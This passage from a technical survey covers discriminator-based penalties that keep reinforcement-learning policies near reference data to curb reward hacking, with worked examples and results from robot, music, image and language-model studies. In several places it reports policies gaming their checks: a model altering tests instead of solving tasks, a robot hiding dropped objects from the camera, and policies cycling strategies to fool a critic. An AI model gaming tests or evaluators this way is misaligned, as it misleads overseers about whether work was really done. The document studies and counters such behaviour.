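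Another option is a frozen model trained only on the reference data. *ExpertGen* (2026), on robot training, describes a reward based on a diffusion model that has learned to remove noise from expert actions. The reward measures how well the model predicts noise added to the policy's action. It doesn't go out of date as the policy changes, because the model wasn't trained on any policy's outputs. But it also doesn't depend on how often the policy repeats an action, so it wouldn't penalize a familiar type of output for becoming too common. Like any learned model, the diffusion model may also be wrong about unfamiliar inputs.

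### What retraining costs

Retraining responds to an exploit only after the policy has started using it. In a task from *Right in the Right Way*, a model could pass by altering the test instead of solving the problem. With a retrained discriminator, this cheating rose around step 30 and then fell back to almost zero. The paper suggests that the discriminator learned to recognize the altered tests once they became common.

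Retraining the discriminator keeps changing the reward for any given output. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained a single language model both to answer questions and to act as a critic that distinguishes its own answers from an expert's. The rewards were stable for arithmetic puzzles and mathematics, but oscillated when the model learned to write poetry. The quality of the poems on held-out prompts also oscillated, although it improved overall.

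The discriminator can also forget how to detect old faults. Its parameters are shared across all outputs, so learning to detect a new fault can change its estimates for an old one. If the policy has stopped producing the old fault, there are no fresh examples to correct the change, and the policy can return to that fault. Cai and colleagues observed their policy cycling through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic.

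A penalty can fall without the discriminator forgetting anything. If C drops from 46% of outputs back to 1%, its frequency matches the reference data again, and the correct log density ratio returns to zero. But if a kind of answer never occurs in the reference data, its correct penalty stays high however rarely the policy produces it, so the discriminator has forgotten something if it stops penalizing such answers.

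Frequent retraining doesn't guarantee useful feedback, even when the discriminator is accurate. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a student trained with Chi and colleagues' method. The student learns from differences in score among eight of its own answers to the same prompt, but the discriminator learns only to score the teacher's answer above them. For a given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all eight answers score the same. In about 8.5% of these groups of eight, the spread of scores was less than 15% of the overall spread, and this share hardly changed over 1,500 steps.

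An ideal discriminator would still give the eight answers different scores whenever their density ratios differed. A real one can reduce its loss much more by distinguishing the teacher's answers from the student's than by ranking the student's answers correctly. If the discriminator in a shift penalty gives every answer nearly the same penalty, the evaluator's score determines which answers become more common.

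Wiliński and colleagues found a similar gap when they used their discriminator to choose the best of 16 answers. The discriminator ranked a random expert answer above a random model answer 83% of the time for adult audiences and 91% for children, but the answer it chose beat a random alternative in only 54% of decided comparisons for adults and 63% for children. They think this was partly because the 16 answers were often very similar.

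*TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports the problem in robot training. The discriminator reached 99.8% accuracy, but the robot's success rate fell from 26.2% before training to 25.4%. Weakening the discriminator to 70–80% accuracy made no difference. The success rate reached 68.8% in a later run with a different discriminator design and a much higher learning rate for the policy. The same design had not helped at a low learning rate, so some of the failure probably came from how the policy learned rather than from its reward. The runs also differed in other ways, so the cause is hard to isolate.

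### Training on old outputs

The usual remedy for forgetting is *replay*, in which the discriminator keeps training on some of the policy's earlier outputs, as Peng and colleagues did with their simulated characters. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) used replay for a network that made computer-generated images look real. Half of the network's images in each discriminator batch came from a store of its older outputs. Without them, according to the paper, the network could reintroduce artifacts that the discriminator had forgotten.

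*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) describes the same cycle in GANs. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) found that adding a single old generated point to the training data improved convergence in a very simple GAN. But it warns that the number of stored samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with the distribution's dimension. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) brought replay to imitation learning, mainly to reduce the simulation required. For text, *ColdGANs* (2020) found that discriminators did worse on samples from an earlier version of the generator, and replaced 1% of the discriminator's examples with stored ones.

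Ma and colleagues applied replay to Generative Adversarial Distillation and called it *persistent negatives*. Negatives are the student answers that the discriminator learns to score low. Half of each discriminator batch is stored comparisons between a teacher's answer and an earlier student's answer to the same prompt. These replace fresh comparisons, so the discriminator does no extra training. The student still learns only from its own new answers.

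Replay changes the reward in their two-answer example, where the teacher gives answer X 80% of the time and answer Y 20%, and the current student does the reverse. With fresh answers only, the gap between the ideal rewards for X and Y was 2.77. Now suppose the stored answers are half X and half Y. A batch drawn equally from fresh and stored answers contains 35% X and 65% Y, and the gap becomes

log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01.

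The student still earns more for X than for Y, but the gap is smaller because the reward reacts less strongly to the student's latest shift toward Y. The smaller gap prevents an overreaction if that shift was a passing fluctuation, but it understates the problem if the student has settled on Y.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on one Qwen and one Llama student, with three other language models as judges. Replay raised the average score across four test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over the version without it. A score of 50 means parity with a reference answer. Scores were higher with replay in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these combinations shared prompts and answers, so they were not independent tests.

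Replay also made the discriminator somewhat steadier. In one run of 748 updates, its accuracy on fresh answers fell below chance six times without replay and once with it, meaning that it scored the student's answer above the teacher's more often than not. Average accuracy was nearly the same (89.4% without replay and 90.3% with it). Each student produced its own answers, so the difference reflects changes in the student as well as in the discriminator.

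They also prove that replay reduces the average squared error of the reward, under three assumptions. A discriminator trained only on fresh answers must be correct on average, so that all its error is random. Replay must reduce that random error by at least some fixed amount. And the squared systematic error that replay introduces must be smaller than this amount. The conclusion follows from adding the two kinds of error, but the proof doesn't establish that real training meets these assumptions.

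The store holds 4,096 comparisons, enough for about 16 steps. It can smooth out short fluctuations, but if a fault returns after 100 steps, the store will no longer hold the earlier examples of it. Other methods keep a longer record. Cai and colleagues draw half of the critic's examples from all of the policy's past answers. *Right in the Right Way* divides its examples equally between recent outputs and a random sample of all outputs since training began, using only those that passed the verifier.

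### Which density ratio replay measures

With replay, the discriminator's ideal output is no longer log(p/q). If a fraction ρ of its policy examples come from a store with distribution h, the ideal output is

log([(1 − ρ)p + ρh]/q).

In the earlier case where C makes up 46% of current outputs but only 10% of stored ones, drawing half of the examples from the store gives a density ratio of 28 instead of the correct 46. If the policy has stopped using the exploit, so that C is back at 1% of current outputs but makes up 46% of stored ones, the estimate is about 24 instead of the correct 1. The penalty is therefore too weak while an exploit is spreading and too strong after it has gone. The lingering penalty may be welcome for an exploit, but it would be just as strong for a good type of output that the policy had briefly overproduced.

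A store of recent outputs causes only a temporary error, because it fills with current outputs once the policy stops changing. Permanently including outputs from the starting policy has a lasting effect. Wiliński and colleagues give their initial data half the total weight whenever they retrain. If a shift penalty used the same weighting in the example, with a starting policy equal to the reference data and a KL-style weight of 1.2, the policy would settle at 86% A, 2% B and 12% C. The exploit would be about twice as common as without replay. Average true value would barely change, from 0.60 to 0.62, because A would also become more common. But the policy would be further from the reference data than developers intended when they chose the weight.

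Replay doesn't distort the ratio for outputs that never occur in the reference data, because their ideal ratio is infinite whether they come from the current policy or the store. Training on old examples helps the discriminator keep rejecting such outputs. Forgetting is most harmful for these outputs, and replay works best for them.

Researchers in imitation learning recognized the mismatch early. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* notes that it could be corrected by weighting each stored example by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability in the store, but found that training worked well without the weights. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) cautions that unweighted replay doesn't guarantee successful imitation, especially when the stored behavior differs greatly from the current policy's. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*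 (2019) instead adds stored samples to both sides of the comparison, so that copying the expert remains the best solution.

Imitation can work with a distorted ratio if the ratio still moves the policy toward the demonstrations. A shift penalty needs a more accurate ratio, because the ratio's size determines how much the evaluator score must rise to offset a departure from the reference data.

For a language model, developers can compute the correcting weights from token probabilities if they know which version of the policy produced each stored answer. But like other density ratios, these weights can become extreme for long answers because small differences per token multiply. A single 200-token answer can get a weight of over 100 million and outweigh the rest of the batch.

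## Keeping training stable and choosing the penalty's weight

Replay slows the changes in a discriminator, but training can still fail in other ways. The discriminator may become so accurate that the policy learns nothing from it, or it may memorize its examples. The policy and the discriminator may also keep changing in response to each other without converging. Researchers working on GANs and imitation learning found remedies for each of these failures. Even when training is stable, developers must still decide how heavily to weigh the penalty against the evaluator's score.

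### How training breaks down

An image generator learns from the slope of the discriminator's output, which indicates what small change would make an image look more real. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that this slope can vanish. Real images and generated images each occupy something like a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values, and two such sheets almost never coincide over any area. So there is a perfect discriminator that returns 1 on one sheet and 0 on the other and is flat around nearly every point of both. If the actual discriminator is within ε of this one in both value and slope, the generator's gradient is smaller than M × ε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the images respond to the generator's parameters.

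To test this, they froze partly trained generators and trained a new discriminator against each one. The discriminators reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. This happened even with a generator that had trained for 25 passes through the data and made remarkably good images. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) calls this a dilemma, because a weak discriminator gives inaccurate feedback and a strong one gives almost none. Goodfellow and colleagues had already changed the generator's objective to avoid flat regions. The survey *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports that this change eases the problem but contributes to unstable, oscillating training.

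A policy trained by reinforcement learning doesn't use the slope, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But training still requires different outputs to get different scores. If the discriminator gives every output a probability near 1 of having come from the policy, GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D(x)), is close to zero for all of them. A penalty based on the log density ratio keeps growing as that probability approaches 1, but the differences between outputs are then mostly estimation error.

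A flexible discriminator with few reference examples can also fail by memorizing them and attributing everything else to the policy. The penalty then falls on anything new, good or bad. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) reports this failure in an experiment that trained a simulated robot arm to lift an object. As training went on, the ordinary discriminator still accepted the 50 demonstrations it had trained on, but it accepted fewer and fewer held-out demonstrations.

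A minimal example shows how cycling happens. Suppose the reference data are a single point at 0, the policy produces a single point at θ, and the discriminator gives any point x the score ψx. The discriminator adjusts ψ to raise the policy's score, ψθ, and the policy adjusts θ to lower it. The solution is θ = ψ = 0. If both update simultaneously with step size η, θ becomes θ − ηψ and ψ becomes ψ + ηθ, so θ² + ψ² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. The pair slowly spirals outward around the solution. With η = 0.1, its distance from the solution grows by 64% in 100 steps.

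### Remedies from image generation and imitation learning

Arjovsky and Bottou called for a softer measure that accounts for the distance between outputs, and the Wasserstein critic provides one. In the minimal example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 unless the policy's point is exactly at 0. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, so it shrinks steadily as the point approaches 0. This addresses the vanishing slope but does not by itself prevent cycling, since the example cycles even though its discriminator already has a critic's objective.

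A critic needs a limit on its slope, and the original Wasserstein GAN imposed one by clamping every weight to a small range. *Gradient penalties* instead add a term to the discriminator's loss that grows as the discriminator's slope moves away from a target. One version uses a target of 1 at blends of reference and generated outputs, and another uses a target of 0 near the reference data. The second version also damps cycling. In the minimal example the slope is ψ, so this penalty adds a multiple of ψ²/2 to the loss. If the multiple is 1 and the step size is unchanged, the distance from the solution falls below 1% of its starting value in 100 steps.

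*Spectral normalization* also prevents steep slopes. It divides each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch any input, so no layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. With ordinary activation functions, the whole network can't magnify it either.

*Label smoothing* counters overconfidence by training the discriminator toward a target of 0.9 instead of 1 for reference outputs and, in some versions, 0.1 instead of 0 for generated ones. This is harmless when the only goal is imitation, but it can weaken a shift penalty. With both targets smoothed, the estimated density ratio cannot exceed 9, however common an exploit becomes. In the three-output example with a KL weight of 1.2, C would settle at 17% instead of 6%, and average true value would fall to 0.35, well below its starting value of 0.58.

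*Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to limit the discriminator's accuracy directly. An encoder turns each input into a noisy code, and the discriminator receives only the code. Training limits the average information the code carries about the input. Telling two equally common sources apart without error takes one bit, so a limit below one bit makes perfect separation impossible. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the inputs serves a similar purpose but has little effect when the two sources are far apart. The encoder instead learns where to add noise so that the codes from the two sources overlap.

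They tested this on a simulated humanoid that learned acrobatic movements from a single recorded clip of each. The average error in joint angles for a dance was 1.31 radians with an ordinary discriminator, 0.80 with a gradient penalty, 0.40 with the bottleneck and 0.15 with both. They describe the two remedies as complementary, since the bottleneck prevents vanishing gradients and the gradient penalty prevents exploding ones. In image generation, however, combining the bottleneck with spectral normalization tended to make training diverge.

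### Treating the policy's outputs as unlabeled

Xu and Denil traced memorization to the discriminator's training labels. Ordinary training labels every policy output as negative, even when it is as good as the reference data, so the discriminator has to memorize examples or rely on irrelevant differences. They proposed treating the policy's outputs as an unlabeled mixture, in which a share η belongs with the reference data and the rest does not.

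The discriminator can be trained without labels for which of the policy's outputs resemble the reference data. The loss for classifying all the outputs as negative includes a contribution from the share η that resembles the reference data. Subtracting an estimate of that contribution, computed from the reference data, leaves an estimate of the loss on the true negatives. A true loss cannot be negative, but a network that memorizes its examples can push this estimate below zero, so the training procedure limits how negative it can become.

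One of their two experiments comes close to the original purpose of a shift penalty. They fitted an evaluator to robot states labeled with the simulator's true reward, not by people, and used the same states as the discriminator's reference data. The robot received the evaluator's score when the discriminator's output was above 0.5 and no reward otherwise. Without the discriminator, the robot learned to exploit the evaluator. In the lifting task, it dropped the object while its gripper was out of the camera's view, and the evaluator's score stayed high. In a stacking task, it blocked the camera's view of the objects. Taking the lowest score from several evaluators didn't solve the problem. With an ordinary discriminator, performance in both tasks rose at first and then declined. With the unlabeled method, the robot did about as well at lifting as one trained on the true reward.

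The method's ideal output is η × q(x)/p(x), which exceeds 0.5 when the density ratio p(x)/q(x) is below 2η. Xu and Denil got their best results in the lifting task with η = 0.5, which puts the cut-off at a ratio of 1. An ideal ordinary discriminator has the same cut-off, so the improvement probably came from less memorization rather than a better cut-off. A lower η made the discriminator reject nearly everything, and a higher one made it accept nearly everything. The right η should rise as the policy improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed and chose it by trial.

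Researchers proposed most of these remedies between 2016 and 2019, for image generators and simulated robots. Recent work keeps some of them; for example, Yao and colleagues still clamp their critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01, as in the original Wasserstein GAN. Work on language models and music has relied more on pacing. Chi and colleagues warm up both models and match their sizes, Ma and colleagues use replay, and Wu and colleagues make the discriminator's updates depend on its confidence. Pacing makes sense for policies that learn from scores, because they never use the discriminator's slope.

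### What the weight controls

In the three-output example, the weight of a KL penalty has the following effect.

| KL weight | Share of C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | −0.41 |
| 1.2 | 6% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 3% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.60 |

If the weight is too small, the exploit dominates the policy's behavior. A large weight turns the task into imitation, and the policy's true value ends up close to the reference data's 0.58. The best weight is about 2, but a developer who cannot measure true value cannot find it directly. Too small a weight looks like the worse mistake here, since a weight four times too small lowers true value by more than 1, while one five times too large lowers it by 0.03.

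That comparison changes if the reference data contain something rare and excellent. Suppose one reference output in 10,000 is of type E, with a score and true value of 5. At a weight of 2, E makes up only 0.09% of the policy's outputs. At 0.4, E makes up 51% and C makes up 34%, and average true value is about 2.0. Setting the weight too high is now the more harmful mistake. If E never occurred in the reference data, its density ratio would be infinite, and a perfect discriminator would exclude it at any weight. The penalty cannot distinguish valuable new outputs from exploits, so increasing the weight suppresses both.

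### Fixed weights, constraints and adjustable multipliers

The effect of a fixed weight depends on the units of the evaluator's score, which are arbitrary. If every score in the example doubled, a weight of 2 would act like a weight of 1. C would rise from 3% to 9%, and average true value would fall from 0.63 to 0.55, even though the evaluator's ranking would stay the same.

Developers can instead set a limit on the amount of shift, which then determines the weight. In the original example, a weight of 2 produces a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats. If the developer sets 0.04 as the limit, doubling the scores does not change the final policy. Someone still has to choose the limit, but its meaning does not depend on the evaluator.

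Training programs usually enforce a constraint with an adjustable weight called a *Lagrange multiplier*, which the program raises when the measured divergence is over the limit and lowers when it is under. Peng and colleagues used this method for the information limit inside their discriminator and compared it with fixed multipliers. Small fixed values performed like an ordinary discriminator, while large ones sped up early learning but gave worse final results. The adjustable multiplier did best overall. However, it adds another quantity that changes during training, and it can overshoot if it reacts late, as a delayed discriminator does.

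### Adaptive source critic regularization

Yao and colleagues studied the choice of weight in most detail. Their design-search method, adaptive source critic regularization, requires each new design z to score at least c̄, the Wasserstein critic's average over the predictor's training data. This is a strict test, which many of the training designs would themselves fail. With f(z) for the design's predicted value and c(z) for its critic score, the Lagrangian combines the goal and the constraint:

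L(z, λ) = −f(z) + λ × (c̄ − c(z)).

The search minimizes L over designs. With λ = 0 the critic has no effect, and with a very large λ the predictor has none, so the search only reproduces designs like those in the data. In theory, the right λ is the one that makes the minimized L as large as possible. If the best design for a given λ violates the constraint, c̄ − c(z) is positive and a larger λ raises L. If c̄ − c(z) is negative, the design more than satisfies the constraint and a smaller λ raises L.

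Finding the best design for every λ would take too long, so the algorithm approximates. It writes λ as α/(1 − α) and tries 200 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. For each one, it draws random candidate designs and picks the one where the slope of L is closest to zero, as it would be at a minimum. If even that slope is too steep, it discards α. Otherwise it computes (1 − α) × L. It then keeps the α with the highest result. Because 1 − α changes with α, this may not select the λ that maximizes L. The procedure is best understood as a heuristic supported mainly by the tests.

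The researchers combined it with Bayesian optimization, a search method that fits a statistical model to the candidates tried so far. They ran the combination on eight tasks, with ten random seeds per task and 2,048 candidates per run. Each run selected a single design, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation of those designs' true values, where higher is better. The constant-weight column shows the best result among α = 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

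| Task | Best in the data | No critic | Best constant weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical test function | −13.0 | −11.0 ± 7.8 | −5.2 ± 3.1 (α = 0.8) | −2.6 ± 1.1 |
| Water-repelling molecule | 11.3 | −52.5 ± 88.8 | −4.4 ± 60.7 (α = 0.2) | 21.3 ± 33.2 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.586 ± 0.193 | 0.654 ± 0.218 (α = 0.8) | 0.570 ± 0.131 |
| Fluorescent protein | 3.53 | 1.43 ± 0.00 | 3.74 ± 0.01 (α = 1) | 3.60 ± 0.40 |
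| Gene expression | 7.12 | 5.65 ± 1.30 | 6.49 ± 1.20 (α = 0.8) | 7.51 ± 0.39 |
| Molecule affecting blood cells | 0.61 | 0.59 ± 0.10 | 0.64 ± 0.02 (α = 0.8) | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
| Robot body shape | 0.88 | 0.61 ± 0.15 | 0.71 ± 0.01 (α = 0.8) | 0.71 ± 0.01 |
| Warfarin dose | −0.19 | 0.16 ± 1.67 | 0.16 ± 1.79 (α = 0.2) | 0.60 ± 1.80 |

No constant weight was best on every task, and for the protein, the best constant setting ignored the predictor. The adaptive weight beat the best constant on four tasks, tied on one and lost on three, although finding the best constant would have required measuring true values. But α = 0.8 did well on almost every task, with an average rank of 2.4 among the six settings, compared with 1.9 for the adaptive weight. The case for adapting the weight is therefore weaker than the case for having a critic at all.

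The method had the best average rank, 3.8 against 5.5 for the next best, because it performed consistently across the eight tasks. It ranked first on only one, the mathematical test function. On six tasks it beat the best design in the data, so the critic did not confine the search to copies of known designs. When each run could test 128 designs instead of one, its average rank improved to 3.0, against 4.6 for the next best.

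The molecule task shows how the mechanism works and how unreliable it is. Only 2.7% of the molecules in the data had two or more carbon rings, and the predictor's typical error was 25.5 on those molecules, compared with 4.6 overall. In an example from the paper, the search without a critic proposed a molecule with two rings, much as the policy in the three-output example moves toward C. With the critic, it proposed a long chain without rings, which scored 22.1. But the standard deviation across seeds was 33.2, larger than the mean of 21.3, so a single run could easily give a poor result.

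Other results were weak too. The selected designs were slightly worse than the best in the data for the blood-cell molecule and much worse for the robot. When the researchers evaluated each method's 90th-percentile design instead of its top one, the average rank worsened to 7.9. They consider this measure less useful because nobody would run an expensive test on a candidate that wasn't the method's best. A version that used gradient ascent instead of Bayesian optimization had an average rank of 7.4, and on the molecule task it averaged −68.6, far below the −5.4 of gradient ascent without a critic.

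### Adding diversity as a goal

A search that maximizes predicted value tends to return many versions of the same design. To prevent this, *Diversity By Design* (Yao, Gee and Bastani, 2025) adds a second penalty, the KL divergence between the new designs and the reference data, with the reference data reweighted so that higher-value designs count for more. It keeps the critic's constraint but applies it to the average over new designs instead of to each design.

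They also replaced the search over 200 values, which they note had no formal guarantee. They derived a lower bound on the minimized Lagrangian that has a single peak in the multiplier, so simple uphill steps find the peak. The new guarantee covers only the bound, which may peak at a different multiplier than the minimized Lagrangian does.

They tested the method on six tasks with six search algorithms and ten seeds. With gradient ascent, the 2024 method's designs were on average 52.1 points less diverse than the dataset, while the new method's were 27.8 points more diverse. The best of 128 designs also improved slightly, from 10.5 to 14.2 points above the best in the data. The median design was less competitive with other methods. The researchers accept this because, in practice, they want to find one excellent design. A weaker median would matter more for a chatbot, whose users receive typical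 outputs rather than the best of 128.

### A second generator

The weight is hard to choose partly because the discriminator and the evaluator reward different things. To pass as reference data, a policy must reproduce the bad outputs in that data as well as the good ones. *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) removed much of this conflict. Its policies learn from a fixed record of past behavior, and its evaluator is a learned value function that tends to overrate actions missing from the record.

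One approach trains a second generator alongside the policy, and the discriminator compares the reference data with an equal mixture of outputs from both. Only the mixture has to look like the reference data, so the policy can produce the high-scoring outputs while the second generator, which receives no reward for a high score, supplies the rest. If the mixture matches the reference data exactly, (p + p₂)/2 = q, where p, p₂ and q are the distributions of the policy, the second generator and the reference data. Since p₂ cannot be negative, p can be at most 2q. The policy can therefore produce any output at most twice as often as it occurs in the reference data.

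In the three-output example, this cap would give 98% A and 2% C, with a true value of 0.94, whereas no KL weight gives a true value above 0.63. The cap also applies to good outputs, so the rare type E could rise only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

An exact match requires a very large penalty weight, because otherwise a large enough gain from C can outweigh the penalty for some mismatch. The following results assume an ideal discriminator and a policy reward of score + w × log D(x).

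| Weight w | True value with one generator | True value with two generators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Very large | 0.58 | 0.94 |

At a low weight, the second generator makes things worse because it dilutes the policy's outputs and hides part of the shift. But it lets the developer use a heavy weight without forcing the policy to imitate bad outputs.

As another safeguard, Vuong and colleagues multiplied the value estimate by the discriminator's output for the action, divided by its output for the recorded action, so an unlikely action gains little from a high estimate. In their tests on simulated robots, the second generator raised scores from 79.8 to 93.8 and from 95.1 to 110.9 on two locomotion datasets, and from 55.0 to 63.9 and from 45.1 to 54.3 on two maze datasets. Removing the multiplier reduced scores on two other maze datasets from 64.4 and 74.1 to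 zero, so the second generator alone was evidently not enough to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the value function.

### Stable training and safe training

Stable training can still settle on an exploit. Suppose again that the discriminator cannot distinguish A from C, and that an adjustable multiplier holds the measured KL divergence to 0.04 nats. The policy settles at 74% C and 26% B. Nothing oscillates and the measured divergence is exactly at the limit, but the average true value is −1.49. A different limit or a smoother discriminator would not reveal the problem, because the measurement does not capture the difference between A and C.

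Some stabilizers make such blind spots more likely. A discriminator with a limited slope can respond only weakly to small changes, such as the faint brightness variations in which CycleGAN encoded its photographs. An information bottleneck keeps the most revealing differences between the two sources and may discard the one that identifies a rare exploit. The robot exploits that Xu and Denil prevented were easy to detect because the discriminator's input plainly showed an empty or blocked camera view. If the robot had found an exploit that looked normal on camera, their discriminator could have trained just as smoothly without removing the reward for it.

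## What happened when a discriminator was added to a learned reward

Few experiments combine a learned evaluator with a discriminator that keeps training alongside the policy. Xu and Denil's robot study is one, and the other close tests come from live music and image generation.

### Chords for a live melody

Wu and colleagues trained a network to accompany a person's melody with chords, choosing each chord before the matching note arrives. The network first learned to imitate pop and folk songs, but published songs rarely contain mistakes, so it had no practice in recovering from its own. They then used reinforcement learning to give it that practice. A group of other networks, which had learned from existing songs which melodies and chords belong together, evaluated its playing. Some measured how well a melody and its chords matched, and others distinguished real pairs from shuffled ones.

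The policy learned to score well by repeating a few simple chords, and variety collapsed. This happened even though training already included a rule that penalized playing the same chord more than four times in a row, a KL penalty that pulled the policy toward a model that reads the whole melody in advance, and an entropy bonus that rewarded randomness in its choices.

Wu and colleagues then added the discriminator, which compares the policy's chords with those of real songs without using the melody. Its reward, −log(1 − D(x)), has the same weight as the coherence score. They kept the earlier safeguards, so the experiment tests what a discriminator adds to them, not whether it could replace them.

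For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trains after every fifth update. After that, it trains only when its reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, is above 1.0. A single sequence earns 1.0 when D(x) is 0.63, and would earn 0.69 from a discriminator that could not tell the policy's chords from real ones. So the discriminator stays fixed until, roughly speaking, it rates the policy's chords as more likely real than not. It trained 40 times during the first 200 policy updates and only 27 times during the remaining 800. The policy therefore had a stable reward to learn from for most of the run, with occasional discriminator updates.

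The table compares results on held-out melodies from the training datasets and on a dataset the policy never trained on. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct patterns a set of sequences contains.

| Training | Harmony, familiar data | Diversity, familiar data | Harmony, new data | Diversity, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
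| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| The songs' own chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Adding the discriminator brought diversity close to that of real songs without reducing harmony. Over three runs, diversity on familiar data averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 1.5) with the discriminator and 20.9 (standard deviation 1.1) without it. The gain in harmony is less certain, because it is about the size of the variation between runs. Diversity also rose with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, from 16.9 to 26.6.

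The diversity measure isn't independent of the training, since it compares chord sequences using one of the evaluator's networks. But both versions of the policy trained against that network, so this probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

Two of the other tests are less encouraging. When Wu and colleagues gave the discriminator the melody as well, which should have helped it catch chords that don't fit the tune, diversity fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. They suspect the extra input made it easier for the discriminator to memorize particular songs.

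They also removed the rule-based penalties while keeping the coherence reward and the discriminator. The policy started producing malformed sequences, in which chords no longer followed the required pattern of a start followed by holds. Nothing in the reference data looks like that, so an ideal discriminator would reject these sequences, but the actual one may have missed them, or its bounded reward may have been too small to offset the gain in coherence score. The schedule may have made the problem worse, because the discriminator stops training whenever the reward it gives the policy is low. A simple penalty for invalid sequences solved the problem, and a rule is more dependable than a discriminator for faults that developers can define exactly.

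Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems: the imitation-only model, an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator, and the new system. One musician complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The new system had the highest average ratings for how well its harmony matched, how quickly it adapted and how much control the musician felt. Its lead over the earlier system was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and control.

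These ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the earlier system had also trained on only one of the three datasets and had no entropy bonus. The musicians never tried the new system with only the discriminator removed. The evidence that the discriminator itself restored variety comes from the simulations.

### An image evaluator that is also the discriminator

The image study is closer to the original problem because its evaluator was fitted to human preferences. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore, a model that learned from people's choices between images. Flow-GRPO, an existing method that simply maximizes the score, produced images that human raters considered lower in quality than those the generator made before this training. Mao and colleagues describe over-saturated color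 as a typical bias of evaluators like PickScore.

Adv-GRPO has no separate penalty and uses PickScore as both evaluator and discriminator. Another generator, Qwen-Image, made eight reference images for each of the policy's prompts. During training, the program compares the average score of the policy's images with that of the reference images. If the policy's average is higher, the program treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the reference images high and the policy's images low.

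This changes how the three parts interact, because each update alters the evaluator itself. The updates add information about which generator made an image, but nothing new about what people prefer. If training replaced the original scores completely, the policy would learn to imitate Qwen-Image. Leaving most of PickScore's layers unchanged presumably keeps some of the original preferences in the score.

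Twelve expert raters compared pairs of images for 100 prompts, with three raters judging each pair. When both methods were trained with PickScore as the reward, the raters preferred Adv-GRPO's images to Flow-GRPO's for quality 70% of the time. The two methods had almost the same PickScore, 22.78 and 22.82, up from 21.70 before training. The raters therefore saw an improvement that PickScore did not measure, which would be expected if part of Flow-GRPO's score came from exploits.

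The raters' 70% preference for Adv-GRPO was over a method with neither a KL penalty nor a discriminator. They did not compare Adv-GRPO with an important alternative, Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. That method reached a PickScore of only 21.84, and Mao and colleagues concluded from sample images that it also looked worse.

The study's most striking figure, an 85.3% preference for aesthetics, comes from an experiment without a discriminator. The main reward in that experiment checked whether a program could read the text in an image. This fixed rule can't learn from reference images, so Mao and colleagues added a second reward that used the vision model CLIP to measure similarity to a reference image. Text accuracy was 0.91 with or without the second reward, compared with 0.58 before training. The experiment shows that reference images can prevent ugly but legible pictures, but it didn't test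 adversarial training.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remained. Training on PickScore produced images with better aesthetics than the untrained generator's but tended to reduce image quality, and training on legibility slightly reduced aesthetics relative to the same baseline. They also report that the policy's images scored higher than the reference images throughout training, which by their criterion is a sign of possible hacking.

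A further experiment dropped PickScore and used only a discriminator, a small classifier on top of DINO, a vision network that had learned general features of images. Raters preferred the resulting images to the untrained generator's for aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and to those of Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore for quality 93.5% of the time. The discriminator had no model of human preferences, and probably did so well because the Qwen-Image pictures were good ones to imitate. Some of the improvement from adding a discriminator to PickScore may therefore also have come from copying a better generator rather than from preventing exploits. A developer whose policy is already better than any reference data would not get this gain from copying.

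### Penalties that a language model writes

A discriminator learns its own criteria, which developers can't easily read. Baldo and colleagues, whose story-writing model came to put "galactic" in nearly every story, developed a method called Dynalize, in which a language model states the criteria in words. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's latest outputs together with their scores. It looks for flaws in the outputs that the evaluator favored and proposes at most one new penalty, which must describe something found in responses to at least two prompts. A smaller model then checks every new output against the whole list of penalties and subtracts 0.5 for each match. Dynalize drops a penalty once the sampled outputs no longer trigger it.

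The counseling run produced 20 penalties and the story-writing run produced 15. Some concern style, such as asking several questions at once, and others concern content, such as a villain who abandons his beliefs after one short speech. By the last step, the story model scored 60.5 on the outside benchmark, compared with 54.8 without penalties, and the counseling model scored 3.80, compared with 3.37. Both models also had higher peak scores with penalties than without.

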